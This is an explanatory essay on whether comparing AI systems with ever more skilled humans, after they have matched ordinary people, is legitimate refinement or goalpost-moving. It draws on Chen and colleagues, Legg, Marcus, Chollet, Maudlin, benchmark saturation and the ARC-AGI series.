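# Raising the human standard after AI has met it: refinement or moving the goalposts

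## What it means to raise the human standard

People usually judge an AI system by comparing it with humans, and as the system improves, they tend to compare it with more skilled humans on the same tasks. Take a program that answers medical questions. At first people ask whether it does better than most of us would. When it does, somebody points out that most of us know very little medicine, and asks whether it does better than doctors. Once it does, the question becomes whether it does better than the best diagnostician alive.

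The humans in such a comparison are the *comparison group*. *Escalation* is replacing that group with a more capable one after an AI system has matched it. Many people find this exasperating. Deni Ellis Béchard opens Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) with a friend who complains that the goalposts shift whenever AI improves, and who thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or better. Others find escalation reasonable because they don't consider it much of an achievement to outperform, for example, people who never learned medicine on medical tasks.

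Money can depend on the answer. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI updated their agreement to let Microsoft keep first use of OpenAI's technology in its products until OpenAI announced that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. The agreement also required an expert panel to verify any such announcement. In its charter, OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work", but the definition doesn't specify which people.

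### What "human-level" leaves unstated

The early definitions of AGI are no more specific. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was editing. That book defines AGI by self-understanding, self-control and the capacity to learn to solve new problems, without any comparison to humans.

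More recent writers do choose a comparison group, but they differ on which one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes the median human, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes "a well-educated adult". *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes "weak" AGI, which works at the level of an average human, from "partial" AGI, which works at expert level on most tasks, and "full" AGI, which works at or beyond expert level on roughly everything. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework, as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), sets several levels. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

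People can easily switch from one of these groups to another while sincerely believing that they have kept the same standard. *From AGI to ASI* equates its median human with the "Competent" rung of that ladder, but the rung refers to *skilled* adults. The two groups are nearly the same when the task is reading a bus timetable, but they differ greatly when it is reading a chest X-ray. The median human can't do that at all, and the skilled adults are most naturally taken to be radiologists.

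Alan Turing seems to have wanted machines compared with the ordinary group. All these comparisons derive from his 1950 imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) argues that Turing meant both the intelligence under test and the interrogator to be average, so a machine would have to make ordinary mistakes to pass. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, made the same point less formally when she remarked that machines don't think like Einstein, "but then neither do most people", and nobody questions their humanity because of it.

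"Human-level" also doesn't specify which tasks count. OpenAI's charter uses economically valuable work. Burnell and colleagues use ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and treat a score below the human median on even one of them as a significant weakness. *From AGI to ASI* describes current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and predicts that the first AGI will be superhuman at many things when it arrives. Because AI systems can be far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, whether they count as human-level depends on which tasks are included.

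A related difficulty is that people often care about a task mainly as evidence of a broader ability. A task used this way is a *proxy test*, and doing it well is not the same as having the ability. Chess was once a proxy for thinking. A program that wins at chess plays chess well, but it may not think well. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make this their main complaint in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They regard high scores on benchmarks, the standardised tests on which developers compare AI systems, as weak evidence of general intelligence because benchmarks isolate narrow competencies by design.

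A *human baseline*, the measured score of a sample of people on a test that AI systems also take, depends on who is tested and under what conditions. Burnell and colleagues want the people and the system to have the same instructions, response format and access to tools, and they propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They admit that tools complicate the comparison. If a model scores higher once engineers connect it to other software, crediting the model with more intelligence is a bit like concluding that a person becomes cleverer when handed a calculator.

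*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations in AI developers' model reports, calls for developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. Developers should also state whether the humans faced the same test as the AI. The standard's example of a difference is grading people only on questions that match their expertise. This can decide the result, because a virologist graded only on virology is a much stronger opponent than the same virologist graded on the whole test.

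These problems get worse at the top of the scale. Burnell and colleagues would rank a system by the share of the human sample it outperforms, with the 99th percentile as their most demanding benchmark. They note that matching the best person in the sample would be a stronger test, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The best person in a sample is also rarely the best person alive. Outside fields like chess, where ratings and tournaments identify the strongest players, the last step in raising the standard probably has the poorest data behind it.

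### Four changes that people run together

When someone complains that the goalposts have moved, at least four different things may have happened.

A critic may compare the system with a stronger group of people while keeping the test the same. This is escalation in the strict sense. The percentile scheme gives the clearest example, in which a system passes the human median and the critic then asks for the 99th percentile on the same questions.

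Researchers may instead have written a harder test. The usual example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks by the AI researcher François Chollet and his colleagues. According to the essay *Summits and Goalposts*, OpenAI's o3 passed the human baseline on the first version in late 2024, with a score of about 80%. A second version came out in early 2025, and a third, in which the system has to explore an interactive environment, in March 2026. The tests got harder for machines, but the human comparison group could stay ordinary, because the appeal of such puzzles is that people find them easy.

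Researchers also have a reason to replace a benchmark that is unrelated to humans, called *saturation*, which occurs when the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) considers a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. To measure how alike the scores are, the paper divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores, *s*₁ − *s*₅, by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio *R*. Its index is exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. The paper computes the standard error as though the test had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so that very large tests don't dominate. On a test of 10,000 questions where the best model scores 95%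 and the fifth-best 94%, *R* is about 0.31 and the index about 0.91, which falls in the paper's highest band.

That calculation doesn't use a human score. Akhtar and colleagues point out that models can reach human level on a benchmark and still be distinguishable from one another, in which case the benchmark is still useful for comparing them. Models can also score about the same as one another while still below expert level. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they examined showed saturation, so many new and harder tests would have appeared even if nobody had wanted to compare machines with people.

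The critic may be asking for a different ability instead of a higher score on an exam the models have already passed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues fault current systems for lacking persistent goals, struggling with long-horizon reasoning and failing to generalise reliably to new situations. Whether asking for these abilities changes the standard is disputed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that flexibility and generality were the original criteria for AGI, and that the people who now claim AGI has arrived have lowered the standard.

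Finally, the critic may add a requirement that the system be cheap, fast or reliable, or that its work satisfy an expert. Some of these requirements matter a great deal in practice. Burnell and colleagues observe that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Others look more like special pleading. In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes and object to standards that nobody applies to individual people. Erika Johnson, summarising the comment for the University of California, gives perfect reliability and instant learning as examples.

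A test can use more expert judges without using more expert human competitors, and vice versa, but bringing in expert judges is easily mistaken for escalation. Suppose ordinary readers like a program's short stories and a critic then asks what literary editors think of them. The editors would be judging the stories, and the program might still be competing against amateur writers.

From here on the subject is escalation, though it seldom occurs alone in real disputes. Chen and colleagues themselves propose three tiers of evidence for general intelligence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the middle includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries. The humans who meet the standard are more exceptional at each tier, as they would be in a pure escalation, but the task also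 changes, from talking to solving set problems to finding things nobody knew. A critic who moves from the first tier to the third has changed the comparison group, the test and arguably the ability, and a defence of one of those changes doesn't automatically cover the other two.

### The AI effect

The older name for this problem is the *AI effect*, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) finds a forerunner of the idea in a 1948 report by Turing. He observed that if we can explain and predict what a machine does, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence" in it.

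The best-known formula comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In *CV*, a page on his website, he says that in about 1970 he remarked that "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who must therefore find another word for whatever a machine can do. He thought they treated animals the same way. Most people misquote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, which turns the remark into a joke about a research field that never gets credit for its successes.

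McCorduck describes the effect in her history of AI, *Machines Who Think*. She writes of "a chorus of critics" who responded to each new achievement, such as playing good checkers, by denying that it was thinking (2004 edition, quoted in Krašovec 2025, *The AI effect today*). The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly complained in 2002 that once people understand how a piece of intelligence works, they dismiss it as just computation.

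The denial sometimes comes before the achievement, although Krašovec, following McCorduck, says it always comes after. In 1980, decades before any program could pass for a fluent speaker, John Searle argued that one could do so without understanding a word. The pattern also has a more charitable reading. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes tasks that stop counting as AI problems once a machine solves them without full-fledged intelligence. In those cases, the machine's success shows that the task required less intelligence than people had supposed. Tesler, McCorduck and Brooks were reporting what they had seen around them, and it would take experiments to establish whether people change their criteria because a machine has met them.

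Escalation works differently from the AI effect, though the two are similar and writers often treat them as the same. In the AI effect, people stop treating a task, such as chess, as evidence of intelligence. People who escalate still accept the task as evidence but compare the program with more capable humans. They still see writing well as a sign of intelligence, for example, but now expect the program to write better than professionals. Escalating therefore concedes that the program has beaten less capable humans, since there is little point in asking whether it matches doctors unless it already outperforms people without medical training. Escalation has to stop once a program beats the best human, whereas people can keep discounting tasks for as long as there are tasks. The AI effect can then take over. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, no stronger human player remained,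 and, according to Scientific American, chess became less important to the discussion of intelligence.

The argument about whether raising the standard is legitimate is mostly about whether the change is goalpost-moving or refinement. *Goalpost-moving* changes the standard after the result is known, in a way that protects a conclusion the old standard would have overturned. *Refinement* makes an underspecified claim more exact, for reasons that don't depend on who has just met it. Asking "yes, but is it better than a specialist?" can be either, and telling which takes rules beyond these two definitions.

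People take roughly three views of raising the standard after a machine has met it. Some see it as an evasion, in which people replace the standard because they dislike the result. Others see it as a correction, because the first comparison was a weak test of the ability in question and the machine's success made that obvious. Still others think there was never a fixed standard to move, because nobody had specified which humans, tasks or conditions "human-level" referred to before the machine came along.

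## The view that raising the standard evades the result

On this view, a system that matches ordinary humans already has human-level intelligence, and critics who then bring up experts and geniuses are avoiding that conclusion. The most prominent recent defence of the view is a February 2026 comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. They conclude that current large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are generally intelligent.

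Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made the same point earlier by comparing the models with ENIAC, the general-purpose electronic computer of 1945. ENIAC was already general, though today's computers are far faster and more reliable. By the same argument, a model can be general even if it does many things rather badly.

As Johnson reports it, Chen and colleagues hold that general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. Much of their case rejects other requirements. General intelligence doesn't require perfection, since few people know even their own specialism perfectly, or mastery of every task, since no individual has that. Nor does an intelligent system have to work the way a brain does or be cleverer than people. Chen thinks the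 debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

They then apply their three tiers of evidence, which they call Turing-test, expert and superhuman, and say that frontier models meet the first two. The evidence for the first tier is an experiment in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as human more often than they identified real people as human. The evidence for the second is olympiad medals. Hardly any humans make the revolutionary discoveries that the third tier requires, so a machine that hasn't made any is in the same position as nearly all of us.

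Belkin points to human exceptionalism as a reason people resist the result. People dislike losing their standing as the only intelligent creatures, much as they disliked what Copernicus and Darwin told them. The authors also blame industry leaders, who set standards by what would be profitable. Either motive could explain why somebody raises an objection, but the objection might still be correct.

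### The consistency argument

The core of the comment is an argument about treating like cases alike. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues assume this and set aside the view that nobody has it.
2. We credit individual people with it by watching how they behave, talk and solve problems. We don't look inside their heads.
3. We don't ask for much. Somebody who can hold a conversation and deal with everyday problems has done enough, and nobody asks to see an olympiad medal.
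4. Current models supply evidence of the same kind, and more of it.
5. So anyone who credits the person and refuses the machine owes us a relevant difference between them, beyond the fact that one is a machine.

In a passage quoted by Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the authors say that we credit people with intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence". There may still be a relevant difference between people and models, but the critic has to find it. The authors test each of the usual candidates by looking for a person, or an imaginable being, with the same defect and asking whether we would call it unintelligent. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models make things up, but people also assert false memories with confidence. Models need far more data than children do, but a chess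 master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year. Models wait for a prompt, but the Oracle of Delphi also waited to be asked.

The method is weaker than it looks because it removes the conditions one at a time. A commenter at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) notes that many people take intelligence to be a cluster concept, which applies when enough of a group of features are present, though no single feature is necessary. Hawking had limited movement but had the other features. A model might lack several at once, and the intelligence of beings who each lack a different feature doesn't settle whether something that lacks all of those features is intelligent.

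The argument is stronger against escalation in particular. Brian Leiter, the law professor who runs that blog, says that LLMs decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because they learn from written opinions, whereas judges often have reasons that they don't write down. But law students have general intelligence, so deciding cases as they do can't show that a system lacks it. Leiter concludes from the comparison only that LLMs are less intelligent than people who understand what courts are doing, and he bases his stronger denial on other arguments.

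A definition of AGI can also require genius by accident. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* examines the common requirement that AGI be able to do anything a human can do. On a modest reading, the machine must do everything one typical person can do. On the literal reading, it must do everything that at least one person can do, including physics like Einstein and chess like the world champion. No human has ever met that standard. One commenter replies that most humans can't do any of the interesting things humanity does, and that for years "AGI" meant a system that could. The essay's answer is that we already have a word for such a system, superintelligence.

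The best reason for a stronger comparison group comes from another commenter at Leiter Reports. We excuse a number theorist who knows no physics because life is short and memory limited. A machine with huge memory and access to huge amounts of data doesn't have that excuse, so perhaps we should expect more of it. The commenter likens the present practice to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path to a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. The machine's greater resources do support higher expectations, but falling short of those expectations is different from lacking the ability, just as a student with every advantage who gets average marks has disappointed the teachers but can still do average work.

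### Where Shane Legg puts the bar

Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made the best-known complaint about raising the standard on X in 2023. As Gary Marcus quotes him, he defined AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks humans can typically do, and thought it wasn't far off. He added that some people now wanted to "set the AGI bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it", which he took as a sign of how much progress AI had made.

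Legg explained his reasons more fully to the mathematician Hannah Fry in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He argued that a system could pass a lower bar while failing at things we expect of people, and that many people would fail a much higher one, even though we believe people have general intelligence. He calls a system that meets his bar "minimal AGI" and reserves "full AGI" for one that covers the whole range of human cognition, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. So he doesn't object to comparing machines with the best humans, as long as the comparison has its own name and doesn't cancel the earlier result.

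Marcus, a longstanding critic of LLMs, replied that Legg was the one moving the goalposts, by lowering them. About eighteen months earlier, Marcus had offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would arrive. Two of his five criteria were beyond ordinary untrained people, and by his account the field generally found them reasonable. If that is right, his demanding standard can't have been a reaction to the success of chatbots, because he set it before the excitement about them began. Legg has also been consistent, at least since 2023. In October of that year he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that AGI meant a machine able to do the cognitive things people can typically do, and he told Fry nearly the same in 2025. The charge of evasion applies only to someone who has changed standards, and on this evidence it is hard to show that Marcus did.

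### The observer from 1995

The thought experiment that Scientific American took from Béchard's friend tries to avoid this difficulty by fixing the date. In it, we go back to the 1990s with systems that discuss science fluently, build websites in seconds, translate speech as people talk and write a serviceable will. An observer from 1995 has no stake in protecting a conclusion from a result that hasn't happened yet. If that observer would call a system "humanlike" and we say "not yet" about the same system, our standard must have changed.

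The only change may be that we know more. In 1995 anything that could talk fluently about physics was a person, who could also remember last week and learn a new job, so the observer would infer those abilities from the talk. A commenter on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* describes this mistake, recalling that people expected a system with GPT's range to do everything else that humans do on a computer, and that it couldn't. The observer's opinion after six months of daily use would be more reliable than their opinion after the first afternoon, and might well be different. Nobody has asked any such observer, so the verdict is a guess made in 2025 about what people used to think. Béchard himself thinks that something is still missing.

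### Knowing how the output was produced

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, offers the kind of relevant difference the consistency argument calls for. He imagines a look-up table that pairs every possible typed input with a suitable reply. A large enough table could handle any typed task, and nobody would call it intelligent, although the people who wrote it would have to be. Good output is therefore only evidence of intelligence. We infer intelligence because it best explains the output, and that inference should use everything we know. We know that a human brain produced the answer when a person without a phone answers a hard question, whereas we know that a large team of engineers built the LLM that answers it.

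Maudlin compares this with buying fruit. In a grocery store, a quick look is enough to tell that something is real fruit, but not once you learn that many people have spent a lot of time making things that only look like fruit.

The best answer is to accept his principle and consider what else we know. LLMs aren't look-up tables. Maudlin grants that a real table might have to be larger than the visible universe, and says that his point was conceptual. Researchers can also partly inspect what happens inside a model. One commenter at Leiter Reports, who has co-written reviews of this research, mentions induction heads, small circuits that detect a repeating pattern in the text and continue it, even if the pattern is new to the model. The same commenter doubts the familiar claim that LLMs only interpolate, or fill in between examples they have seen. LLMs work in spaces with so many dimensions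 that virtually every new input lies outside the examples, so the claim is hard even to state precisely. The commenter isn't convinced that models have reached human level, but thinks that we are still learning how they work.

Maudlin sometimes writes as if we already knew that LLMs are unintelligent, as when he says they prove that an unintelligent system can produce good outputs without being larger than the universe. On the other side, Bergen admits in Johnson's account that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building them. Behaviour can also support Maudlin's view. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* likens top models to a wheel rather than a human leg, and points out that they passed for human in conversation while miscounting the r's in "strawberry", a mistake few people would make.

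Suppose Maudlin is right that we should ask more of machines than of people. His argument supports examining the mechanism, or setting tasks that nobody could have prepared the system for. It doesn't support replacing ordinary people with experts as the standard, because a look-up table could contain an expert's answers too.

### A definition that shifts

Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, complains that Chen and colleagues don't keep to their own definition. They define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics say that some of those tasks need a body, Chen and colleagues call this anthropocentric bias, and remark that we would think an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. But a definition that measures machines against humans was already anthropocentric. Story says the alien might be intelligent and still not count as AGI on that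 definition, because it lacks human abilities such as motor control. Will Conner adds that the example shifts the subject from general intelligence to intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) identifies another shift, from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use for superintelligence and that calls to mind science-fiction robots.

The authors can reply that they introduced the definition as informal and as a starting point. They say they are working out the concept from cases, including Einstein, aliens and oracles, instead of stipulating it. They also explicitly distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence. The definition covers "almost all" *cognitive* tasks, which arguably leaves out moving an arm. Many others had already left such things out. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence,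 Where's the Finish Line?*, common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

Mitchell's history is a problem for the evasion view, though, because dropping physical tasks when machines turn out to be bad at them makes the standard easier after the result. Working out a concept from cases is a respectable way to do philosophy, and a critic who meets an LLM and decides that fluent conversation proves less than people used to think is doing the same thing. Chen and colleagues can't reasonably revise the concept as they go along and treat revisions in the other direction as bias.

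### Objecting to the double standard without claiming AGI

Legg shares the complaint about double standards but still denies that AGI has arrived. "We're not there yet," he told Fry in December 2025. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports his forecast. He thought models were already far better than people at languages and general knowledge, but said they failed at things ordinary people do, such as picking up the skills of a new job over time, or seeing that a blue car is bigger than a red one and only looks smaller because it is further away.

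A critic who asks for abilities like these isn't applying a double standard, since most people would pass. Some of the philosophers' objections also set requirements that most people meet. Elisa Freschi rejects the comparison with the slow chess master because infants learn a language from a tiny fraction of the data that an LLM needs, which suggests to her that they learn differently. Conner, who says he is no expert, finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations, but notes that this is disputed. A commenter at Leiter Reports suggests that companies keep models from developing their own goals because they want predictable products. Nearly every child learns from few examples and forms new goals, so Chen and colleagues can't reject these requirements as a double standard and need a different argument.

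Legg's own test shows how easily one can reintroduce a demanding standard. He would give the system perhaps thousands of tasks on which he knew typical human performance, and it would fail if it fell short on any of them. If it passed, a team with full access to its internals would spend a month or two looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and it can't. If the first stage had 1,000 tasks, each of which 99% of people could do, and the abilities were independent, a given person's chance of doing them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Abilities tend to go together, so the real figure would be higher, but a good many people whose general intelligence nobody doubts would still fail. Legg could answer that companies run the same model in millions of places, so a gap in it turns up everywhere, whereas other people can cover for a gap in one person. That may be a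 good reason to require more of the machine, but under the consistency argument he has to state it.

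## The view that raising the standard corrects a weak test

One reason to ask more of a machine than of a person is that the same test can show different things about them. A person who passes the bar exam can probably also explain a contract to somebody who hasn't read it, keep track of a case for months and learn the routines of a new office within a few weeks. The exam covers little of this, but it works as a proxy because people who have the abilities it tests tend to have these others too.

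Suppose a company trains a model on an enormous amount of legal text, perhaps including old exam papers, and it passes too. The model may have the other abilities, but its pass is much weaker evidence of them, because the training could have taught it to pass without giving it those abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts that AI systems will combine superhuman ability in some fields with subhuman ability in others, and will mix real insight with mistakes few humans would make even within a single field. If that is right, knowing which abilities go together in people is a poor guide to which go together in machines.

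On this view, a critic who asks for something further can accept that the model passed while denying that passing shows the broader ability, an inference that people had only ever checked on humans. Chen and colleagues ask their opponents for a relevant difference between the person and the machine, and a serious candidate is the different ways the two became able to pass.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

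*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, meaning how much skill it gains, on tasks nobody prepared it for, from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. Chollet argues that skill alone is a misleading measure because developers can raise it as high as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. If one player reaches a certain chess rating after a few hundred games and another reaches it after ten million, they are equally good at chess, but the first has learned far more from each game.

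This is also Chollet's answer to people who complain about the AI effect. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability that they could have used to learn many other things. A program can play well without that ability. Its programmers needed intelligence to write it, and he thinks the complaint confuses their intelligence with the program's. He concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

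He accepts task performance as the right measure when people only want the task done. For example, a machine that reads addresses for a post office doesn't need to be able to learn chess. So his argument applies to claims about intelligence, not usefulness.

This view also doesn't support everyone who raises the standard. If developers can produce skill with enough training, they can produce expert skill the same way. As with Maudlin's look-up table, comparing the model with better lawyers therefore wouldn't remove the doubt. Asking the model to learn something new might, and ordinary people could serve as the comparison group.

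### What a milestone leaves out

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Legg in 2023, reaches a similar conclusion without a theory of intelligence, by looking at what happened after machines reached a milestone. He defends some moving of the goalposts. Models now have general understanding, learn from a few examples and reason, and people had expected abilities like these to be enough for AGI. Yet the models still haven't taken over most office jobs. Patel thinks it reasonable to conclude that those jobs, and intelligence, involve more than he had realised.

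This view is hard to assess because people often notice that an AI lacks something before they can say what it lacks. They usually suggest memory, judgement or learning on the job, but none of these is defined precisely enough to settle an argument. If critics can describe the gap only after the AI has passed the old test, they may have discovered a real weakness in the test, or they may be looking for an excuse to reject the result.

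In their reply to Chen and colleagues, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that similar outputs can come from very different processes. They give the example of pigeons that psychologists trained in the 1960s to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could also sort photographs they had never seen, but that didn't show that they could reason abstractly or apply what they had learned elsewhere.

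The better evidence for this view is a 2025 study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same final ratings as the people. But when the evidence was mixed or thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the uncertainty was stated in the input. Comparing only the final ratings would have missed this difference. However, the study covers only one task, and some people are overconfident too, so it is stronger evidence that agreement can hide a difference than that the models lack general intelligence.

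They also cite medical studies in which models kept answering correctly when key information was missing, but gave unstable answers after minor changes to the questions. Answering correctly without that information suggests that the models were relying on some other clue, which is the failure people worry about with proxy tests.

The economic evidence in the reply is weaker. It includes the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and 2023 studies that found AI systems could reliably do few workplace tasks. Models have changed a great deal since those studies, and a productivity forecast depends on how fast firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do.

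### Standards that moved down

The same authors also accuse the other side of moving the goalposts. They say some later writers weakened the original standard for AGI by basing it on broad success on benchmarks, and others by basing it on the share of economically useful work a system can do. Like Chen and colleagues, they suspect commercial motives, though each side thinks these motives have distorted the standard in the way it objects to.

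The charge is only partly right. The older definition they rely on comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 condensed about 70 definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition treats ability as a matter of degree and sets no pass mark that anyone could have lowered. But a fixed set of exam questions is much narrower than a wide range of environments, so accepting success on the exam as proof of success across that range does make AGI easier to claim.

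In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Huang had made a similar declaration months before Astra came out. His standard, whatever it was, therefore didn't depend on Astra.

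The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game to the Wozniak coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. These percentages don't show how Astra compares with people, since an ordinary person would score close to zero on that tier of FrontierMath. The evidence for the imitation game came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities.

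The comparison also separates Astra from OpenAI's other systems. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had generated the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several did together. People who say that "AI" has met a standard can easily make this mistake, because the word covers all the models.

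One of the tests in the comparison does have a threshold. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus cited these criteria in his reply to Huang. Anyone can check whether a system has done the tasks, though the choice of tasks and the threshold of eight are open to dispute.

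### Marcus's calculator

Marcus's 2023 reply to Legg contains another argument for a high standard. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, but Marcus wouldn't buy a calculator just because it was better at it than most people, or even everyone. He expects it to be right every time, just as he expects a car to move forward when he presses the accelerator. He says an AGI should do what people ask, or recognize when it can't and decline. He compares Legg's standard to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven.

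The argument works well for products, but it doesn't really support a stronger comparison group. Marcus rejects both the average human and the best human as standards and asks instead whether the machine does its job, which is a different question from whether it is intelligent. A calculator is almost perfectly reliable but not intelligent, and many intelligent people are unreliable. Marcus's definition of AGI requires only resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", and a machine could meet that definition while being less reliable than he would accept in a calculator.

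His argument is stronger when he compares AI with ordinary people. He says that beating untrained humans doesn't tell us much if the machine had memorised a large amount of relevant data and they hadn't. He then lists things that typical people could do and, in his judgement, the models of 2023 couldn't, such as coping with odd situations on the road, answering questions about a film they had just watched, and learning the rules of a game from brief instructions. The list is out of date as a description of AI, but a critic who asks for these abilities isn't asking AI to match a genius.

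### The ARC-AGI series

Chollet's benchmark is an example of this kind of correction. Its designers have replaced the test twice while still recruiting ordinary people to take it. In the first version, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, so that neither people nor machines gain much from education. Every task is unique, so memorising answers doesn't help.

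The test lasted from 2019 to 2024. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop had set up a foundation to run the competitions, and its report, *ARC Prize 2024*, took the unclaimed $600,000 grand prize as strong evidence that no solution existed yet. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 had passed the human baseline. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the 2024 competition showed that a harder version was needed to keep research moving. Keeping research moving would be a reason to replace a benchmark even if nobody doubted what the earlier result showed.

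The second version kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people took an average of about 300 seconds per task, compared with about 30 on the first version, so the new tasks were harder for humans too. The foundation tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people had solved each task within two attempts, while language models without extra reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24%.

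Reasoning models then improved, and the foundation came to suspect that some of the improvement came from a shortcut in training. A developer can have a model generate huge numbers of puzzles like those in the test, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, until hardly anything in the test is new to the model. The foundation's evidence is a transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers in a task to the colours ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC data in training. It doesn't show how much of the score came from that data, or that anybody included it deliberately.

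The third version, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system finishes it in *a*, the system earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. Each level is weighted by its number, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck earns (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, for that game.

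At release, the best score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The squared formula lowers scores compared with a plain count of solved levels, but it can't fully explain results this low. Testers stop a run at five times the human count, so each level a model finishes earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. A model that finished every level, however slowly, would therefore have scored at least 4% overall, but these models left most levels unfinished.

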